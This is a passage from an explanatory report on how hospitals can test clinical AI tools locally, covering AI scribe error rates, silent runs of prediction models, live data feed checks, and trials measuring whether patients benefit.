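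Feng and colleagues also inserted either a repeated finding or irrelevant text. Neither added medical information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

Changes in wording have had mixed effects. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), replacing professional terms with lay ones lowered small models' scores by at most about two points, while inserting false information lowered them by seven or eight. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared GPT-4o with physicians at judging how urgently patients needed care. GPT-4o initially scored slightly higher than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), but its score fell ten points when patients described the same symptoms in more colorful language. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones.

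*Humanity's First Exam* tests how reliably models answer 544 non-medical questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 0.97<sup>16</sup> = 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions, so a hospital can use repeated runs to find which kinds of visit or record cause errors. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a tool that reads only text may score higher.

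Some tests have found that models answer medical questions consistently. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that both models kept the same central meaning across 30 repeats and five rewordings of questions about H5N1 bird flu. But a model can also be consistently wrong, so repeated runs don't replace checking the answers. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong answer under all five wordings for 77 of 200 exam questions.

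### How often note writers make errors

Published error rates for AI note writers vary widely. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models rejected any suspected error it could reasonably dispute. At least one error remained in 31.3% of notes. One of the study's physicians confirmed 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in another sample.

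The same three products had errors in 43.4% of notes from UK primary care consultations and 28.3% of notes from US clinic visits, so a hospital can't assume another hospital's rate will apply to its own visits. The products had no patient record to consult, which might have prevented them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

How strictly reviewers mark the notes can affect the error rate more than which product wrote them. When Fox and colleagues varied the marking standard on a subsample, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. They also cite an evaluation in which Bergman and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such products, tested one product on 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without automated help found them in 6.2%.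 This evaluation comes closest to testing one product across several sites, but the overall rates don't show whether it did worse in some countries than in others.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite another maker's evaluation, in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of sentences. If such errors fell at random across sentences, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

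In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, physicians assessed 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits in 2024 (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

Clinicians' own notes are the fairest comparison for AI-written notes. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports that the Veterans Health Administration tested 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians on recordings of standardized visits and found the AI notes consistently lower in quality. The 30 raters did not know who had written each note, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*.

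Summaries have errors too. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that a study in Nature found safety gaps in 17% of the summaries from Google's personal health agent. Patients use that agent themselves, so the rate is weak evidence about a tool that summarizes hospital records for clinicians.

### Marking a sample from every department

A local test starts with a random sample of visits or records from each department, record system and language in which staff will use the tool. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* shows why language matters with an example from a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, where Epic's note writer turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun".

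The hospital should also add extra visits of the kinds most likely to cause errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK family doctors, 38% of those using note writers reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex history. The extra visits should include telephone calls, because two of the three products in *One note in three* described physical examinations that could not have happened. The hospital should report results for these extra visits separately so that they don't inflate the overall error rate.

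Before anyone marks a note, the hospital needs written definitions of the errors. The examples below come from *One note in three*.

| Error type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Important information from the visit or record is missing | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, but the note has no diagnosis |
| Invention | Nothing in the visit or record supports the text | The note lists examination findings from a telephone call |
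| Wrong patient detail | The patient's identity, history, allergies or medicines are wrong | The patient takes ibuprofen, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Wrong status | A plan or option appears as something already done | The patient still needs a heart tracing, but the note records it as performed |

Reviewers need to rate an error's severity separately from its type, because a missing vitamin and a missing allergy are both omissions but carry different risks. UC Davis rated the risk each error would pose if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Failing to mention a supplement scored 1, wrongly stating that a patient was on methadone scored 3, and putting an incorrect dose in the treatment plan scored 4. A hospital could count errors that score 4 or 5 as serious.

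Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the UC Davis form, but each marked the notes from their own visits, and nobody else marked those notes independently. For at least part of the sample, two clinicians should each compare the note with the recording without seeing the other's marks.

The percentage of notes on which they agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two clinicians each find a serious error in 10 of 100 notes, but only five of those notes are the same. They agree on 90 notes, although half of each clinician's flagged notes are ones the other passed. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

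κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If kappa is low, the markers should discuss the notes they disagreed on, tighten the definitions and mark a fresh sample. Written definitions can help a lot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two AI graders judging how important details were had a kappa of 0.18 without a written scale, while a different pair using a written scale reached 0.66. The two pairs graded different sets of details, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

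### What zero serious errors can prove

Suppose the clinicians mark 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious errors. The true rate could still be about 1%. If a share p of all notes has a serious error, the chance of finding none in n notes is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

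This is called the rule of three. For n = 300, the limit is 1%. The UC Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months, so a 1% rate would have meant about 75 notes with serious errors. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 notes with no serious errors. If the clinicians find one serious error in 300 notes, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The limit applies to the whole sample, not to each department. Dermatology supplied only 11 of the notes that UC Davis physicians marked. If a department had 11 notes with no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still be up to 24%. A hospital that can't mark hundreds of notes from every department can start with the departments where an error would do the most harm, and use the tool only in departments where it has been tested.

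The rule also assumes that the markers catch every serious error. If they catch only half and find none in 300 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Running the same recording through the tool several times doesn't increase n, because the notes all describe the same visit. Repeat runs are still worth doing for some visits, to see whether a drug, dose or allergy changes from one run to the next. A summarizer can be tested the same way, with the documents in a different order each time.

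### Using another model as the marker

Marking thousands of notes by hand is expensive, so makers and hospitals increasingly use a second language model to compare each note with its transcript. These automatic markers are much better at spotting wrong text than missing text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested eight marker designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The markers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (guessing would achieve 50%).

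Missing information leaves no text for the marker to examine. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. The more sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If 5% of a hospital's notes had an important omission, then among 1,000 notes it would catch about 18 of the 50 with omissions and wrongly flag about 59 others. Clinicians could use it to help choose which notes to read, but not to confirm that a note was complete.

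A hospital should test an automatic marker as it would any other model, using clinicians' existing marks on the same notes as the labels. The sample must include notes that the automatic marker passed, or the hospital won't find the errors it missed. The hospital should measure sensitivity separately for omissions, inventions and wrong patient details. It also has to choose the marker's threshold using its own notes, since none of the thresholds from Fox and colleagues' benchmark worked on notes from the commercial products.

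The marker's model and instructions should then stay fixed. In *One note in three*, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, with nothing else changed. If the hospital changed its marker and its note writer together, it could not tell which had changed the error rate. None of the three products in that study came with a version number, so the hospital should at least date every test and, with patients' permission, keep the recordings to run again when the maker announces an update.

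## Checking the live data feed and running the model unseen

When a hospital tests a model on past patients, it uses records that staff have had months to complete and correct. A live model receives whatever the record contains at the moment of prediction, through software that the earlier test may not have used. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of these differences on a model that predicts which patients at University of Michigan Health will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. The research archive behind the model received data between a day and a week after staff entered it. For daily predictions, the team built a second feed that lagged by less than eight hours.

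The two feeds often gave different values for the same patient on the same day. A laboratory result could appear up to a day before the flag marking it as abnormal. Doctors often cancelled or changed medication orders. The feeds also used different codes for the same ward locations.

The model ran for almost a year on 26,864 hospital stays, and no clinician saw the scores. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's archived records. Ötles and colleagues later ran the model on the archived versions of the same 26,864 stays and got 0.783. This splits the fall into a part due to the passing year and a part due to the feed:

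0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 (change over time) + 0.016 (difference between feeds).

The model did slightly better on archived data in the second year, so the whole fall in performance came from the live feed. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the predicted risks themselves became less accurate mainly because of changes between the years, including the pandemic. But any hospital can use the method to separate faults that engineers can repair from changes in patients.

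### Checking the feed

The hospital starts by listing every input the model needs, with its source in the live record, its unit and its coding system. Mismatched codes are a common problem. *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (Marteau, Hornback and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of Shriners Children's, a system of more than 22 hospitals that switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 coding in 2015. Only about half of the old procedure codes shared a standard meaning with a new one, so a model trained on one set could fail to recognize the same operation in the other. The study also found entries in the wrong table, such as observations filed as procedures.

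Next, the hospital saves each input as the model received it, then pulls the same patients' records from the archive and compares the two. At Michigan, most corrections to the records arrived within 30 days of discharge, so it is reasonable to wait a month before pulling them. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences affected the model's performance, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the archived values. Replacing the medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, while replacing most other groups barely changed it.

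The hospital should send the model blank, stale and wrongly scaled values in a test system and decide when it must give no score. CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns when a patient on the general medical ward may die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that CHARTwatch's training records included a body temperature of 6,932 °C. The developers capped every measurement at its 1st and 99th percentiles, which made 38.3 °C the highest temperature the model could receive. Capping stops absurd values from distorting a score, but a temperature typed as 369 instead of 36.9 would reach the model as 38.3 °C, a fever. CHARTwatch also fills gaps with the patient's last known value, so a deteriorating patient can look stable if the feed breaks.

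Delays in the data feed can shorten the warning a model gives. CHARTwatch runs hourly, typically takes two and a half minutes, and can fall back on data up to three hours old if the latest extraction fails. Data that old may be acceptable for predicting deterioration over two days, but it would not be for the Epic sepsis model at Emory, where the typical warning came only 1.4 hours before clinicians suspected sepsis. The hospital should time every step from the nurse taking a measurement to the score appearing on a screen.

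The last check is that the score, which may pass through several systems, reaches the right patient's record. At the University of California San Diego, a sepsis model's score goes through a device interface into a row of the patient's chart, and that row triggers the nurse's alert, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. A hospital can test the whole route with invented patients, including two with the same name, one who changes wards and one whose duplicate records staff have merged.

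### Scans and slides

A model that reads images needs the right ones in the right format. One CT examination can contain several series, and a routing rule might send the wrong one. The hospital can check for this with an acceptance test, sending a few examinations from every scanner and protocol through the live route and confirming that the model used the intended series and gave the same score as when someone loads the files directly. The test should include images the model ought to reject, such as a side view sent to a model for frontal X-rays. The hospital should repeat the test after scanner upgrades, since one upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate in Grampian.

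*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child's swollen kidney will need surgery. In a silent run on 523 kidneys at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, a format fault reduced its AUROC from 0.90 on past images to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the preset threshold, the model flagged every kidney.

The team first suspected that the model was performing poorly because the new patients were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Giving the model each child's age and whether the kidney was on the left or right raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before scoring raised the AUROC to 0.84.

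The repaired model was still not ready. At the preset threshold, its specificity was 26%, compared with 69% on past images. Kwong and colleagues had also chosen the repair by testing changes on patients from the same silent run, which could make it look better than it was. They retrained the model and did a second silent run on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.92, sensitivity 99% and specificity 52%.

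Pathologists distinguish verification, which tests a system on a curated set of slides, from validation, which tests it in production on the laboratory's slides as they arrive. A curated set can't show whether the system finds every eligible case or returns results in time. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for validation, which three institutions used to silently run EAGLE, a model that predicts a lung-cancer mutation from ordinary stained slides. The software repeatedly searches for new cases, avoids submitting a slide twice to the same model version, and records every failure. A laboratory can then measure the share of eligible cases found, the failure rate and the turnaround time. The paper shows that the software works at three sites but doesn't establish EAGLE's accuracy there.

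### Designing the silent run

Once the feed works, the hospital can start the silent run on every eligible patient. For each prediction, it logs the patient, the time, the exact inputs, the model version, the score and any error, and adds the outcome when it is known. It suppresses repeat alerts by the planned rule, as in the test on past patients.

A hospital can also use complete logs to test other models on past requests. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun (2022) studied models in live use at three German hospitals and fed the logged requests from one hospital to models trained at the others. These models averaged an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.942 for the hospitals' own models. A buyer could compare two products in the same way, without installing both on the wards.

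The log should also include the time of the first sign that clinicians were already worried, such as an order for a blood culture, so that the hospital can separately report alerts that came before it. Models other than the first Epic sepsis model can also reflect clinicians' suspicions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that models using only administrative data and records of staff activity came close to published results for models using the full record.

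Tools that answer questions need a different test design, because they produce nothing until someone asks. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital made decisions about patients awaiting surgery as usual before putting their questions to a chatbot. A tool that reads notes can run unseen, as a risk score can. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month run on 884 notes about side effects of cancer treatment. The system's severity grades matched human review in 62% of notes, and it detected side effects less well overall than it had on past notes.

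The run must last long enough to include enough patients with the condition. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes 62 such patients, the same number as in the test on past patients. MetroHealth, with about five sepsis cases a day, would have enough in two weeks. Mass General Brigham's two small rural hospitals would need more than three months, or about 13 months for a margin of 5 points. Past rates can be a poor guide to how many cases a run will include. In a silent run of a chest X-ray model for COVID-19, only 38 of 375 examinations (10.1%) preceded a deterioration, half the rate in the earlier test, according to *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*.

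Pou-Prom and colleagues note that there is no accepted rule for how long a silent run should last. They suggest considering how many clinical systems feed the model and what updates the hospital has planned, as well as event counts. The run should include at least nights, weekends and a change of junior doctors.

During the run, a clinician who is not treating the patients should review a sample of flagged patients who stayed well and unflagged patients who became ill. A data engineer should look at the same cases, because the fault may be in the inputs. At Michigan, 46 hospital stays had live and archived scores that differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of them, the live feed had been down for much of the stay.

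The hospital sets the criteria for ending the unseen run before the model produces its first score. Duke's innovation institute agrees on performance targets with clinicians before it builds a model, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. Its measures include the number of alerts per shift and the time it takes to check each one. The figures below are illustrative examples for a sepsis alert.

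| Measure | Example of a pass | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who got a score | At least 99% | Repair the feed and start again |
| Scores in the wrong patient's record | None | Stop until someone finds the cause |
| Time from test result to score | Under 30 minutes for 95% of scores | Speed up the feed or drop the slow input |
| Sensitivity and PPV before clinicians suspect sepsis | At least 50% and 20% | Change the threshold and test it on new patients |
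| Alerts per shift | No more than nurses agreed to check | Raise the threshold or cover fewer wards |

A missed target in the silent run deserves attention because the gap can widen after launch, as it did with CHARTwatch. Clinicians had recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each true one, and the team chose a threshold that gave a PPV of 40% on past patients. The PPV was 31% in the silent run, or 2.3 false alerts for each true one, and 27% after launch, or 2.7.

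### What silent runs have found

Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that the methods of these evaluations vary widely and that no formal guidance exists, so the results below are not strictly comparable. The Stanford figures come from *DEPLOYR*, in which Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) silently ran 12 models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. *From prediction to practice* is the source of the figures for missed MRI appointments.

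| Model | Length of silent run | AUROC on past data | AUROC in silent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile* infection, Michigan | 12 months | 0.778 | 0.767 |
| Kidney surgery, Toronto, first run | About 5 months | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 12 blood-test models, Stanford | 5 weeks | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Missed MRI appointments | 13 months | 0.65 | 0.61 |

All 12 Stanford models performed worse live, by 0.01 to 0.08. Corbin and colleagues say that changes in the data, inputs that weren't available in time and imperfect mapping may have contributed, but they did not separate the effects of each. They recommend basing the final decision to launch on the silent results. In the MRI study, the most predictive input was the reason for the appointment. "None given" made up 13% to 15% of the reasons in most training years but later fell to 5% or 6%, so a change in how staff filled in that field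 may have reduced the model's accuracy.

Silent runs also catch faults that have little to do with the AUROC. During CHARTwatch's run, St. Michael's switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the team had to rescale the new results. The team also dropped medications and nurses' notes from the model because the database connections were unreliable, which did not reduce its accuracy. At Duke, a silent trial exposed label leakage in a sepsis model for children, as Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) report in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*.

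### Limits, delay and the duty to speak up

A silent run can't show how clinicians will respond to the output, since they never see it. It may also miss some technical problems. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, built a silent mode into AI Consult, a language-model tool that comments on clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that staff had to watch clinicians using the tool to discover that slow systems were delaying its feedback, a problem that testing before deployment had missed. A silent run can also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 scores reaches the wrong record, the true rate of such errors could still be one in 1,000.

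One objection to silent runs is that they delay useful tools from reaching patients. CHARTwatch's run was planned for four months, and the pandemic extended it by six. Sun's results also suggest that skipping the silent run would make little difference for some models, because the locally trained models' average AUROC at discharge was only 0.006 lower on live data than on past data. However, the AUROC of one hospital's delirium model on the day of admission fell by more than 0.04, and Sun works for the company that developed the models.

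The objection is stronger against long silent runs than short ones. A hospital can detect a model that flags every patient within days, while measuring sensitivity precisely can take a year. The hospital can also use the time to train staff and plan how they will respond to alerts. If the data feed is sound and early accuracy is acceptable, the hospital can then start using the model with a few teams, as St. Michael's did with two of seven, and keep collecting cases.

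It is harder to decide what to do when the hidden model flags a patient who may be in danger. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent deployment complicates informed consent and clinical equipoise, the uncertainty about which option is better that justifies a trial. That uncertainty exists at the start of a silent run. Acting on the Toronto model's first scores would have meant treating every child as a likely surgical case. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold of version 2 of the Epic model to catch 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, about seven in eight alerts were false. Patients in a silent run still receive their usual care.

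Withholding the model's findings from the treating team is much harder to defend once a person has confirmed the danger. If a reviewer sees a collapsed lung on a flagged scan and the radiologist's report does not mention it, the reviewer should call the treating team at once, and the hospital should log the call because it may change the outcome. For a sepsis score, a weekly review would come too late to help, and an hourly one would amount to switching the alerts on. Before the silent run begins, the hospital should therefore agree with its ethics committee which findings must be reported to the treating team, who will call them, and how strong the interim results must be to end the run early.

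## Finding out whether patients benefit

After the silent run, once clinicians see the output, the hospital can measure whether patients do better. An accurate output helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it in time, and an effective treatment is available.

### From output to outcome

Many of a model's correct alerts may not help patients. Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 600 of them. Clinicians already suspect sepsis in half of those, which leaves 300. Staff see and act on 70% of the remaining alerts, so 210 patients get antibiotics earlier. If earlier antibiotics save one in 20 of them, the model prevents about ten deaths, or one for every 100 patients with sepsis. Raising the model's sensitivity from 60% to 70% would save about two more lives, while getting staff to act on every alert at the original sensitivity would save four or five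 more.

Some tools fail because clinicians don't have time to use them. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CanRisk, an online tool for estimating the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, which general practitioners reported took longer to complete than a typical appointment. The paper argues that developers should decide who will act on a prediction, and how, before they build the model. It also points out that an accurate model of psychosis risk may prevent little illness, because there are few effective preventive treatments.

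Advice can also come too late. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, first considered running its language-model tool, AI Consult, when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda instead had the tool check each part of the record as soon as the clinician finished it.

Experts may disregard good advice, too. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone did better than either group.

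### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's test of an eye-screening model in Thailand showed these problems early. The model screened for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The model was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

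Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes thought these referrals unnecessary and spent time retaking or editing the photographs. The clinics also had to send the images to a remote server over slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in its first two hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

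Rejecting blurred images is sensible, but automatically referring the patients sent people on needless journeys. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside patients' records to decide who needed to travel.

Later studies reported good accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists who checked its work detected 84.8%, both with a specificity of about 95%. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease in a clinical setting.

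Google has licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. About 1 million of these would be in Thailand, according to Google (2025). The published figures show that the model grades photographs well in working clinics. Saving patients' sight also depends on whether they reach a specialist and get treatment, which neither study measured.

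### Breast screening in Sweden

The main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, was the rate of interval cancers, a measure closer to patients' health. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

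Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also use the AI to help find cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
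| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. It found 12% fewer interval cancers with the new method, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore passed narrowly, and the headline about a 12% cut overstates the result. A hospital can rely on the finding that Swedish radiologists did far less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

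The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, finding about 80 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers may have been growing too slowly ever to cause illness, so finding them would not have helped those women. There were fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer larger ones with AI, which is encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths.

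### Sepsis alerts

The evidence on sepsis alerts is more mixed. Two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego introduced COMPOSER, a model that sends alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the launch, while a statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4% without the alerts. From this difference, the paper estimated that the alerts saved 22 lives.

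That estimate depends heavily on the statistical model's prediction. The mortality rate was 10.3% before the launch, so it actually fell by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from predicted deaths that did not happen.

An alert can also change which patients count as having sepsis. The Sepsis-3 definition relies on staff ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do this for patients with milder illness. The two departments recorded 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, which adds up to about 110 more cases than the earlier rate would have produced. If all 110 extra patients had mild illness and would have survived anyway, mortality among the other patients was 10.5%, no better than before. Winter infections could equally explain the increase, and patients were about as ill at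 the onset of sepsis in both periods. A hospital can avoid the problem by also counting deaths among all emergency patients.

There is some evidence that care improved. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, but did not change significantly at the other, a specialist referral hospital.

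*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use, including COMPOSER. Care generally became faster or more thorough. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three were not randomized. In the only randomized trial designed to measure mortality, the benefit was concentrated in patients the algorithm had classed as high-risk.

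One of the nine studies followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used an alert called TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. All the patients had alerts, so the comparison at best measures the effect of a quick response. Clinicians may also respond faster when a ward is quiet or a case is typical, and those patients might do better even without an alert.

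A small randomized trial suggests that how an alert is delivered can matter more than the model's AUROC. The trial used Epic's sepsis score, which had performed poorly in outside tests. It assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to usual care or to an early-warning flag that also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours with usual care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. It is unclear from the trial how much of the benefit came from the pharmacist.

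### Language-model tools in use

Some of the best evidence on language models in practice comes from two 2025 studies of AI Consult at Penda's clinics. In the first, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated a sample of records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The reported figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

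OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and helped analyze it. The ratings were also noisy, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 when two physicians judged whether the same record contained an error.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was a randomized trial whose outcome depended less on the written record. The trial randomized 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and analyzed 9,347 patients. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

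After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with AI because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Pipeline clinic, for example, supplied 585 control patients and only 90 AI patients. The trial therefore did not prove a benefit, and it makes a large one unlikely.

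The records did improve again. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the tool made no clear difference to antibiotic use in patients with fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. Average spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

Several things may explain why better records did not lead to measurably better health. Only about 2% of treatments failed, so there was little room for improvement. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can also make care look better than it is. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem. At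 two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan, saw a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. Physicians there examined and treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

AI tools for patients can leave them worse off than having no tool. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

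| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used a model, and did about as well at choosing an action. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

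Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. When a language model played the patient, the results were better than those of the human participants and only weakly related to them. The three models are now old and the scenarios were invented, so current products may do better. A hospital that plans to offer patients a chatbot still needs to test it with people like its own patients.

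### Ignored alerts, misplaced trust and lost skills

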